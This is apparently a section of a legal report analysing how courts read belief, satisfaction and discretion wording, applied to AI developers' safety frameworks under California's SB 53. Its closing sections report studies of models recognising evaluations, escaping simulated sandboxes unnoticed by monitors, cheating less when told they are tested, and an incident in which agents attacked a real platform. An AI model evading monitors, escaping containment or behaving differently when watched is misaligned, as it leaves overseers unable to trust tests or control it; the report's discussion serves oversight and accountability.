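Private agreements often leave a decision to one side's judgment. If the other side objects, a court has to decide what words such as "satisfactory", "in good faith" or "reasonably believes" require. The party making the judgment usually has money at stake, as an AI developer does, so in that respect these disputes are closer to disputes over AI safety commitments than cases about ministers and agencies are. But the person complaining is nearly always a customer, employee or investor, whereas a developer makes its safety promises to the public.

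### Contracts that depend on one side being satisfied

Amelia Hopper agreed to sell land for $57,500 to Peter Mattei, a property developer who was planning a shopping centre next to it. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase. The sale depended on an estate agency obtaining leases for the shopping centre that were "satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper pulled out before the 120 days were up. She argued that Mattei had promised nothing, because he could always say he disliked the leases, and the trial judge agreed.

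In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the California Supreme Court reversed that decision. Mattei's promise was not illusory, since he had to judge the leases honestly and could not reject good ones just because he regretted the purchase.

The court divided satisfaction clauses into two groups. If a clause concerns commercial quality or whether a machine works, a court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or judgment, honest dissatisfaction is enough. The court put Mattei's clause in the second group because a reasonable-person test would not work for a lease, which has too many relevant features, including its length, its rent and the tenant's finances.

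Both sides in a dispute about a safety framework could use this distinction. A filter that is supposed to block requests for nerve-agent recipes is much like a machine that either works or doesn't, which favours an objective standard. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on at least as many factors as whether a shopping-centre lease is satisfactory, which favours an honesty test. The clause "if we are satisfied that our safeguards are adequate" raises both questions.

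The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, favours the objective standard. Under section 228, a court should prefer to read the clause as requiring what would satisfy a reasonable person in the same position, if that is practicable to decide. Under the commentary, the parties can choose otherwise if they leave no doubt that honest satisfaction is enough. Section 228 would therefore help a challenger more against "if we are satisfied" than against "if we are satisfied in our own judgment, reasonable or not".

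In most satisfaction cases, someone claims to be dissatisfied in order to avoid paying, and the court asks whether the claim is honest. It would apply the same test to a developer that claimed to be satisfied in order to release a model, asking whether the executives were really satisfied with the safeguards or only wanted to launch on time.

Under California's Civil Code, a court interprets an ambiguous contract against the party who caused the uncertainty if other methods of interpretation have not resolved it. For a framework, that party is the developer. This rule cannot turn "we determine" into "we reasonably determine", because "we determine" is weak but not ambiguous.

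All these rules depend on a contract, and members of the public usually have none with the developer. When SB 53 makes the framework binding, a court could use *Mattei* to interpret the framework's wording, but there would be no bargain between two parties from which to infer intent.

### "In the opinion of the Company"

Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP oil tanker, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic early on 11 May 2009. Nobody knows for certain what happened. His employment contract entitled his widow to $230,265 unless, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", his death resulted from his own wilful act. BP concluded that he had killed himself and refused to pay.

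In *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for Mrs Braganza by three votes to two. Lady Hale said the court had to decide whether BP was entitled to form its opinion, not how Mr Braganza died. She also said that a party whose decision affects both sides' rights has a clear conflict of interest. Courts therefore imply a term requiring that party to decide honestly and rationally.

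Rationality is a lower standard than reasonableness. Lady Hale quoted Lord Sumption, who described it as a minimum objective standard for a person's mental processes that requires some logical connection between the evidence and the reasons. She borrowed both parts of the *Wednesbury* test from public law, so a court can examine what the company considered as well as what it concluded.

BP lost because it had not properly considered the relevant matters. A five-person team had investigated for about four months, but its purpose was to improve the company's safety systems. The team listed six points that suggested suicide, including emails about family or money worries. The manager who decided on the payment adopted the team's conclusion without making his own enquiries. He did not ask whether the evidence was strong enough to overcome the inherent improbability of suicide, or properly consider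 that Mr Braganza might have gone on deck to check the weather before a planned repair. Nobody argued that the manager's decision was arbitrary or perverse.

A developer could make the same mistake by reusing a report. Suppose its engineers write a careful report on which of two filters works better, and an executive later relies on it to conclude that the better filter is adequate, even though nobody has considered whether either one is good enough.

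BP also had to prove that its opinion was reasonable, because the clause was an exception to its duty to pay. A challenger could argue that "we will not release a model unless we determine that it is safe" has the same structure, with a prohibition followed by an exception that the developer must prove. The argument would be ambitious under SB 53, because the Attorney General must prove that the developer broke its promise, and the determination is part of that promise.

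*Braganza* is not easy to apply. Of the nine judges who heard the case at its three stages, five would have let BP's opinion stand. The majority relied on the special duty of trust between employer and employee, and Lady Hale accepted that courts may expect less of most contractual decision-makers than of a modern state. According to Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on*, English courts have since been lukewarm about the decision in cases on large commercial contracts.

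Mrs Braganza's case also differs from one about a public promise. She had a contractual right to a definite sum and lost it because of BP's opinion. Releasing a model takes no contractual right from a member of the public, so a court would need another reason to imply a duty of rationality. In California, the best available reason is that SB 53's duty to comply would mean little if a developer could satisfy it with an irrational determination.

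### "In its sole discretion"

California courts read a duty of good faith and fair dealing into every contract, and it normally limits how a party may use its discretion. But it offers little protection when the contract expressly allows what the party did. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), a tenant asked to sublet its office space at a profit, and the landlord ended the lease to collect the higher rent itself. The California Supreme Court found no breach, because the lease allowed the landlord to end it in response to such a request.

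In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a California appeal court held that it could not use good faith to override Warner's express right to do nothing. Warner could market early recordings by the singer Tom Waits or, if it chose, not market them. A music company that would have earned royalties wanted to license some of the songs for a new album, but Warner refused unless Waits approved, and he did not. The court said good faith could override such a right only in the rare case where a literal reading would make the whole agreement illusory. This agreement was not illusory because Warner had already paid an advance.

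Under this rule, a court may add a duty of good faith to a promise that would otherwise commit a party to nothing, but leave a broad discretion alone if the rest of the contract contains real obligations. A developer whose framework contains firm promises about security and reporting could therefore argue that its unlimited discretion over releases should stand. A challenger would reply that Warner's contract was a trade between two businesses that could each refuse the terms, whereas the public had no chance to bargain for an advance or anything else in return for the developer's discretion.

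### Directors' decisions and safety monitoring

Delaware law governs the duties of directors at many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company. Under its business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in gathering information, a judge will not consider whether the decision was wise.

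Honest directors can still be held liable if they did not inform themselves before deciding. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute oral presentation, without seeing the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the price was well above the market value of the shares. Delaware then let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders seeking damages from a director now usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

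*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows when a failure to monitor safety amounts to bad faith. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to a shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and reports of contamination reached managers but not the directors. The company answered that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring the company's central risks, and food safety was central to Blue Bell's business.

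Preventing catastrophic misuse is at least as central to a frontier AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. Under that case, a board that never asked for test results would face a serious risk of liability, even if it sincerely trusted the engineers. But the duty requires only a genuine effort to monitor, so a board that received regular reports and misjudged them would probably not be liable. Many developers already have the committees and reporting lines that Blue Bell allegedly lacked.

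Directors also may not knowingly break the law for profit, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case that followed a mine explosion that killed 29 people. If a board compared SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty with a week's revenue and decided to violate the company's framework, its directors would breach their duty of loyalty even if the decision made money. They would not commit this breach if the framework required only an honest determination and they honestly made one.

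Company law protects the public only indirectly. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and any damages usually go to the company. The business judgment rule is meant to protect directors from second-guessing by shareholders. A factory owner cannot defend against a neighbour's pollution claim by saying that the board made an informed business decision, and the rule is similarly unlikely to protect a developer sued for breaking its safety framework.

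### Partnerships that chose between belief and reasonable belief

Delaware limited partnership cases provide some of the best evidence of what the word "reasonably" adds. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply most of the money. Delaware lets the partners replace the usual duties of loyalty and care with whatever standard their agreement sets, so its courts have had to compare agreements that differ by a word or two.

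In *DV Realty Advisors LLC v. Policemen's Annuity and Benefit Fund of Chicago* (2013), Chicago pension funds removed the general partner of a property business after it delivered one year's audited accounts almost six months late and the next year's about ten months late. The agreement allowed removal if the funds "in good faith determine[d]" that it was necessary for the partnership's best interest. The trial judge thought good faith included observing reasonable commercial standards. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the standard was purely subjective and that the funds had met it.

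The court borrowed a test that still leaves some room for objective evidence. A determination fails if it goes so far beyond reasonable judgment that it is "essentially inexplicable on any ground other than bad faith". A developer could lose if it determined that its safeguards were adequate after they had failed every test, because a judge could infer that nobody believed the determination. A developer with mixed test results and an optimistic chief executive would probably win.

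The court contrasted the clause with one it had considered three months earlier in *Norton v. K-Sea*. That clause protected a general partner's action only if it was "reasonably believed" to suit the partnership. According to Quimbee's *Norton v. K-Sea Transportation Partners L.P.*, Kirby Corporation had offered $329 million for K-Sea, a shipping business, including $18 million for the general partner's special payment rights. Investors complained that the general partner had taken too much for itself.

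The investors lost even though the word "reasonably" had given them an objective test. They never got to use it because another clause treated good faith as conclusively established if the general partner relied on an expert's opinion, and the general partner had obtained an opinion that the price was fair. According to Justia's *Norton v. K-Sea Transportation Partners, L.P., et al* (2013), this ended the dispute about good faith, and the court upheld the dismissal of the complaint.

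By contrast, the agreement in *Allen v. Encore Energy Partners* (2013) required only that the decision-makers believe a merger was in the partnership's best interests. An investor objected to a merger with the company that controlled the general partner. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware LLC Partnership Law Update* explains that this contractual standard had replaced the usual duties, and the complaint failed. Evidence of weak bargaining might have helped show that the belief was unreasonable, but it did not show that the decision-makers privately thought the merger was bad.

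A clause that makes reliance on an adviser conclusive proof of good faith still has conditions. In *Brinckerhoff v. Enbridge* (2013), the general partner had to reasonably believe that the subject was within the adviser's professional competence (Potter Anderson, *Brinckerhoff v. Enbridge Energy Co., Inc. et al*). *Conclusive Presumption of Good Faith in MLP Agreements* (Hannigan, 2013) concluded that that year's decisions validated such clauses. But in one of them, *Gerber v. Enterprise Products Holdings*, the Delaware Supreme Court let an investor use the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing to challenge reliance on an adviser's opinion. The opinion had not addressed whether investors received a fair price for the asset being sold. The investors in *Norton* had not raised the implied duty in this way.

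### Boardwalk and the second opinion

The Boardwalk litigation shows what can happen when an organisation needs an expert's opinion and strongly wants a particular answer. Loews Corporation controlled Boardwalk, a gas pipeline partnership with public investors. The partnership agreement let Boardwalk's general partner buy out those investors if it received an acceptable legal opinion that the partnership's tax status had harmed, or was reasonably likely to harm, the maximum rates its pipelines could charge.

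In March 2018 the federal energy regulator proposed a change in tax policy. In a preliminary assessment, Boardwalk itself expected the change to have a roughly neutral effect on its rates. Loews asked the law firm Baker Botts for the opinion. The firm reasoned that removing the tax allowance would reduce Boardwalk's maximum rates, because those rates depend on costs and costs include the allowance. It assumed that the proposal would not change and set aside whether anyone would bring the proceedings needed to reduce the rates. A second firm, Skadden, then advised that it would be reasonable to accept the opinion. The general partner bought the units for about $1.5 billion, and the regulator almost immediately issued final rules that had no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates.

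The trial judge found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith and awarded the investors almost $700 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award in *Boardwalk Pipeline v. Bandera Master Fund LP* (2022). The general partner had reasonably relied on Skadden, so under the agreement it was conclusively presumed to have acted in good faith and was protected from damages. The agreement also provided that the general partner "shall not be required to act in good faith" in decisions such as the buyout, although Delaware law does not let anyone remove the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing.

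On the investors' second appeal, *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2025), a majority held that the first legal opinion had to be honest in its own right. Otherwise, the court reasoned, an opinion given in bad faith could trigger the buyout as long as another firm called it acceptable. The general partner had therefore breached the agreement, though it still owed no damages. In January 2026 the court returned to the trial court the claims that Loews had caused the breach and profited from the buyout. Morris James' *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026) explains that the dissenting judges thought it was enough that the lawyers sincerely believed their opinion, based on their own understanding of the agreement.

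A developer could end up in a similar position with its outside evaluators. Suppose its framework requires an independent finding that the safeguards are adequate. The developer tells the evaluator to assume that no attacker will try more than ten times, though its logs show attackers trying hundreds of times. The evaluator finds the safeguards adequate, and a consultant confirms that the developer can reasonably rely on that finding. Under the 2025 reasoning, the consultant's approval would not validate a finding that the evaluator did not honestly believe. The approval might still protect the developer if the framework made reliance on advisers conclusive.

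The public would have a good objection to such a clause, because nobody outside the company agrees to a safety framework. Boardwalk's investors, by contrast, chose to buy units in a partnership that had disclosed its one-sided terms for years, and Delaware gives unusual weight to freedom of contract. California's Attorney General could argue that a developer cannot write itself a presumption that binds the state, and a court would probably be reluctant to let a private document settle a question under SB 53.

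### Opinions published to investors

Securities law instead examines what a company tells investors about its belief. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had to file a registration statement before selling shares to the public, and in it the company wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue over false or misleading registration statements without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

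In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. If a chief executive says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available" and is honestly mistaken, she has not made a false statement. But the Court identified three ways an opinion can still lead to liability, and each could apply to a developer that writes "we believe the risks are adequately mitigated".

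Anyone who states a belief also states a fact about their own mind, so the developer's statement would be false if its executives had privately concluded that the safeguards did not work. The Court added that an insincere opinion creates no liability if it happens to be correct. A developer that privately doubted its safeguards would therefore not be liable under section 11 if they turned out to be adequate, though it would have broken a promise to release the model only if it believed them adequate.

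A statement of belief can be false because of a fact it includes. Suppose a developer writes that it believes the risks are adequately mitigated "because outside experts tested the final model for six weeks". If the experts tested it for three days, or tested an earlier model, the statement is false even if the developer's belief is sincere. A challenger can prove this from contracts and test logs, without showing what anyone believed. A developer can avoid the problem by giving no reasons, but customers and investors may then find the statement less convincing.

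**The company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion.** An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry, and may be misled if it never consulted a lawyer or ignored its lawyers' advice. Similarly, someone who reads that the risks are adequately mitigated would expect serious testing, and could be misled if the company had tested almost nothing or its own safety team had advised against release.

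The company does not have to disclose every doubt. In one of the Court's examples, a company can leave out that a junior lawyer questioned a practice six senior colleagues approved. An AI developer could probably also leave out one tester's objection to a safeguard that the rest of the team had examined and endorsed. The omission would be much harder to defend if the objector led the only team that had tested the safeguard against biological weapons.

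A statement's context and precision, and any limits disclosed with it, affect what a reader expects. The Court thought a company's belief that it has 1.3 million televisions in its warehouse implies a more detailed investigation than a belief that it has enough to meet demand. "We believe fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds" therefore implies more testing than "we believe the risks are adequately mitigated". If the same document says that the tests covered only attacks in English, a reader has little basis to complain that it didn't mention other languages.

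To sue over an omission, an investor must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge whose absence makes the opinion misleading. The Court called this "no small task". It sent the Omnicare case back for the lower courts to decide whether the funds' complaint was specific enough.

*Omnicare* could help the Attorney General enforce SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements. The Court said its reasoning also reflects the general law of misrepresentation, especially where the speaker has knowledge the listener cannot get. A developer fits that description well. But SB 53 does not specify whether to read a statement as a security researcher, a customer or an ordinary citizen would, and each would expect a different amount of testing.

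Section 11 is of limited use to the public. It protects people who buy registered shares, and its test is what would matter to a reasonable investor, who may care about a catastrophe mainly because of its effect on the company's value. Many other federal securities claims require proof of an intent to deceive or something close to it. The law concerns what the company tells investors, so a developer that honestly disclosed its poor safeguards could comply and still release a dangerous model.

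### Claims made to sell a product

Advertising law is stricter about timing, because the Federal Trade Commission requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Objective claims are those that evidence could support or refute, such as "blocks 99 per cent of attacks", while "the friendliest chatbot around" is mere sales talk. A company that makes the 99 per cent claim without evidence breaks the rule even if it sincerely believes the figure and later tests confirm it.

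*Pfizer* (1972) concerned advertisements claiming that a sunburn treatment relieved pain. Pfizer had relied on medical knowledge about the ingredients without running proper tests on the product. The Federal Trade Commission decided that consumers are entitled to assume an advertiser has a reasonable basis for such a claim, but it dismissed the complaint because its staff had not proved that Pfizer lacked one.

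How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the product, the type of claim, the cost of testing, what experts in the field consider reasonable, and the harm if the claim is false. The last factor would favour requiring more evidence for a claim about catastrophic risk. If an advertiser claims a particular level of evidence, for instance with the phrase "independent tests prove", it must have at least that much.

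The commission applied the rule to AI in 2025, when it acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The commission said that independent testing found the tool 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose text, and that the company had trained it only on academic writing. The commission ordered Workado to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

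The statement "We believe the risks are adequately mitigated" is harder to challenge than a specific percentage. But under the Federal Trade Commission's policy on deception, an opinion can be deceptive if the company does not honestly hold it, if the company misrepresents the basis for it, or if consumers reasonably take it as a statement of fact. A corporate customer that reads the sentence on a sales page might well assume that tests support it. The developer would then need to have had those test results when it published the page.

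In California, the Attorney General and some other officials can demand that an advertiser produce evidence for a factual claim, but private plaintiffs must prove that the claim is false or misleading. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a campaign group sued a maker of homeopathic remedies and argued that the company should have to prove its remedies worked. A California appeal court placed the burden of proof on the group instead. A campaign group challenging an AI developer would similarly need its own evidence, and could not win just by pointing out that the developer had published none.

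The rule fits a sales claim better than a promise to the public. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft emails may not care whether it could help a stranger make a nerve agent, so a false statement about that risk might not affect the purchase. A framework a company publishes for regulators may not be advertising, unless its sales staff use it to win customers. The rule also requires evidence for claims about the present, and the commission has less to check when a company promises how it will make future decisions.

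### What each wording usually requires

The answers below assume that someone has the right to bring the claim. They can also depend on the kind of agreement, because a court may read the same words differently in an employment contract than in a partnership agreement.

| Wording | Question a court asks | What usually defeats the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfactory to us", about something measurable | Would a reasonable person in the same position be satisfied? | Evidence that competent people would have accepted the result |
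| "Satisfactory to us", about taste or complex judgment | Was the satisfaction or dissatisfaction genuine? | No evidence of another motive |
| "We believe" or "in good faith determine" | Did the decision-makers honestly hold the view? | Mixed evidence that an honest person could have read either way |
| "We reasonably believe" | Could a reasonable person with the same information have believed it? | A careful inquiry, or a clause that makes an adviser's opinion conclusive |
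| "In the opinion of the company", in an English contract | Was the opinion honest, and did the company consider the right things? | A record showing that it considered them |
| "In our sole discretion" | Does any duty of good faith limit the choice? | Express permission to do what the party did |
| A published statement that "we believe the risks are adequately mitigated" | Is the belief sincere, are the stated facts true, and did the company make the inquiry a reader would expect? | No specific omitted fact that contradicts what the reader would expect |
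| "Our safeguards block 99 per cent of attacks", in an advertisement | Did the company have a reasonable basis before it made the claim? | Sound tests that it completed beforehand |

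## How to prove that a belief was unreasonable

Suppose a framework allows a release only if the developer reasonably believes that fewer than one attack in a hundred gets past its safeguards. The chief executive approves a release on 3 March, and in May an attacker gets through and causes serious damage. California's Attorney General sues. To prove that the belief was unreasonable, he has to establish the date of the decision and what the developer knew by then, work out what a reasonable developer would have concluded, and show that this developer did not meet that standard.

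The same evidence can help prove a breach of a clause that requires only an honest belief, because a court following *DV Realty* can infer bad faith from a decision that nothing else explains.

### From the date to the gap

The relevant date here is 3 March, because the developer kept or broke its promise then. But if the framework also covers keeping a model available, and the company's monitoring showed attacks getting through in April, the Attorney General could also challenge the decision to leave the model online. By then the company knew more, so its belief would be harder to defend.

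Next he must prove what the developer knew. California's Civil Code generally treats a company as knowing what its employees know and should have passed on. An engineer's report of a failing filter can therefore count against the company even if the chief executive never read it. The report would help him less if the clause required only the chief executive's honest belief, since a report she hadn't read couldn't have affected what she believed. Under a reasonableness test, the company is also accountable for what it would have learned from ordinary inquiries.

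Expert witnesses would usually explain what a reasonable developer would have concluded. They may disagree about AI, but they can show some gaps in the developer's evidence with arithmetic. Suppose the developer tried 50 attacks before the release and none succeeded. If the true success rate were 3 per cent, all 50 would still fail about 22 per cent of the time (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, the developer would have needed about 300 attempts without a success (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

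A statistician could explain this to a judge without knowing how the model works, and the Attorney General would not have to prove the true success rate. The developer could answer that it had other evidence, such as months of data from a similar model with the same filter. But 300 is a generous figure, because it depends on real attackers being no more inventive than the testers.

### Why an accident proves little on its own

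In a hypothetical set of 1,000 releases, developers decided on 900 carefully and 100 carelessly. If 1 per cent of the careful releases and 5 per cent of the careless ones end in accidents, there are nine accidents after careful decisions and five after careless ones. Most accidents therefore follow careful decisions, even though carelessness makes an accident five times as likely. Learning of an accident raises the probability that the decision was careless from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent, but a civil claim ordinarily requires more than 50 per cent.

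People tend to overlook this once they know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked participants to judge whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. A challenger can guard against the objection that hindsight shaped an expert's opinion by giving the expert the release file as it stood on 3 March and asking for an opinion before revealing what happened in May.

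California's Evidence Code also bars a challenger from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. If a faulty filter leads to an accident in March and the developer fixes it in June, the challenger cannot use the fix to prove that the developer was negligent in March.

Courts sometimes infer carelessness from an accident alone, for example when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, because that rarely happens to careful surgeons. Nobody has enough experience of AI failures to say that they rarely happen to careful developers. An accident is much better evidence of carelessness when the company knew that something similar had happened before. The California Attorney General takes this approach in the suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company ignored or missed earlier warning signs.

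### Where the evidence is

The public sees only part of the evidence that a challenger would want.

| Evidence | What it can help prove | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and logs | Whether the conclusion followed from the data | A summary published with the model |
| Written dissents | That the company knew of a particular doubt | Nothing |
| Records of departures from the framework | That the company skipped a step it had considered necessary | Whatever the company chooses to report |
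| Outside evaluators' reports | What competent people concluded from similar information | The published version, sometimes with redactions |
| Incident reports to the state | That a similar failure had already happened | Anonymous annual totals, from January 2027 |
| Unredacted versions of published documents | What the company withheld | A description of each redaction and the reason for it |

The Attorney General does not need to file a lawsuit before asking for these records. *Government Code section 11181* lets the head of a California department, such as the Attorney General, inspect records, summon witnesses, demand documents and send written questions during an investigation. The California Supreme Court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that a court can enforce an investigative subpoena even when no formal hearing is pending. The demand must be within the investigator's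 authority, reasonably specific and relevant.

Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He was investigating incidents including a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose.

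A private plaintiff normally has to sue before getting any documents from the company, and may lose before that point if the complaint alleges too few facts. Companies can also withhold confidential legal advice. They cannot withhold a test result just because they sent it to a lawyer, but they may be able to withhold a discussion of what the result means for their legal position.

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the redacted information for five years, which is longer than the four years a plaintiff has to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. But this duty covers only information removed from a published document, so it doesn't cover raw logs or an email objecting to the release if they were never part of that document.

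Logs can also contain evidence that the company has not found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems. The company found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. It noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had an AI model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

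A company can now search 481 million transcripts, so "we could not have found it" is a weaker excuse than it was when people had to read transcripts themselves. It would be unfair to treat the company as having known everything in them, but a court could reasonably ask whether anyone searched for the obvious warning signs before the release.

### What employees can disclose

An employee may know which report to ask for. According to the text published by AGORA, SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them when they take information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but not when they give it to a journalist.

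The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The same phrase appears in *Liversidge*, and a court today would probably apply it objectively. The employee needs real grounds but does not have to be right. An engineer who reports that the company skipped a required test is still protected if another team had run the test and she had no way of knowing.

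Belief wording weakens this whistleblower protection. If the framework says "we will release only if we determine that the risk is acceptable", an engineer who thinks the determination was foolish may have no reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. She would instead have to show that the danger was specific and substantial. If the framework listed the required tests and the company skipped one, she would have a much clearer violation to report.

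Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which employees need only a good-faith belief to use. The company must update the employee every month and share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. A challenger can use these reports to prove that officers and directors knew of a warning, because they cannot easily deny having received it.

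If the company punishes a covered employee, she has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the disclosure. An employee outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An outside evaluator is apparently not covered, since SB 53 refers only to employees.

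The public cannot obtain these disclosures because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The same exemption covers incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, the Attorney General can share evidence from an investigation with other enforcers who agree to keep it confidential, and can present it in court. Most people therefore can't read internal documents until they appear in a court filing. Until then, they can compare what the company published at different times, such as two versions of a framework, or a safety claim and a later incident report.

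### The missing benchmark

Even with the complete file, a challenger has to show what a reasonable developer would have done with it. Bengio and colleagues found that most frameworks lack numerical risk limits. They also found no standardised external audits and few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks.

Industry custom can help show that a belief was unreasonable. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone develop biological weapons. This is only one episode, but an expert could cite it as evidence that leading developers treat an inconclusive test as a reason for caution. A company that treated an inconclusive test as permission to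 release would have to explain why it departed from that practice.

Industry custom can also be too low a standard. The same update reports that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A developer whose safeguards failed that often could truthfully say that they were typical. American courts have long refused to treat following custom as a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and most tug companies didn't supply one. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

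One rival's practice can show that a precaution was available and affordable, as radios were in 1928, when the barges sank. It is less useful for showing how much risk is acceptable. In the 2025 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta's rule for a high-risk model is not to release it, while Microsoft requires further review and mitigations. The two companies also define high risk differently. A court would need a reason to choose the stricter rule beyond the fact that a competitor had promised to follow it.

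Technical standards might eventually be more useful. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says it hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. It is not trying to impose requirements, and it acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several existing methods of managing risk. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

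SB 53 would give new standards some legal effect, because a large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Once a standard for testing safeguards exists, a company that departs from it will find it harder to say that nobody knew how to test them well.

For now, a developer's own past practice is probably the best benchmark. If it ran ten kinds of test on its last model and three on this one, it has to explain why the other seven stopped being necessary, even if the industry hasn't agreed on the right number. It may have a good reason, for example that the seven never found anything the other three missed. This benchmark favours companies that were never careful, because their past practice sets a low standard. A challenger to one of those companies needs to point to rivals' practice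 or a plain error of reasoning, such as inferring a 1 per cent rate from 50 attempts.

### When a reassuring test is not enough

A developer will usually defend its belief by pointing to tests that the model passed. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, partly because the result depends on who did the testing, how many attempts they made and what tools the model had. By late 2026, models also often suspected that they were being tested and may have behaved differently as a result.

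In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the accompanying *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026):

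- Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. Overseers who rely on reading a model's reasoning have less to read.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do), 45 per cent of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15 per cent.

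Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64 per cent of runs. The 45 per cent figure excludes those runs, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figures don't show how often the public version would escape. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But the results weaken a belief based mainly on the claim that "our monitor would have noticed".

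A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

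Other evidence points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that added a line to one task saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed. peralice spent a few days on the work, tested only one environment, and calls it very tentative. But a developer whose model reacted like that could not treat a clean test result as good evidence of how the model behaves when nobody mentions a test.

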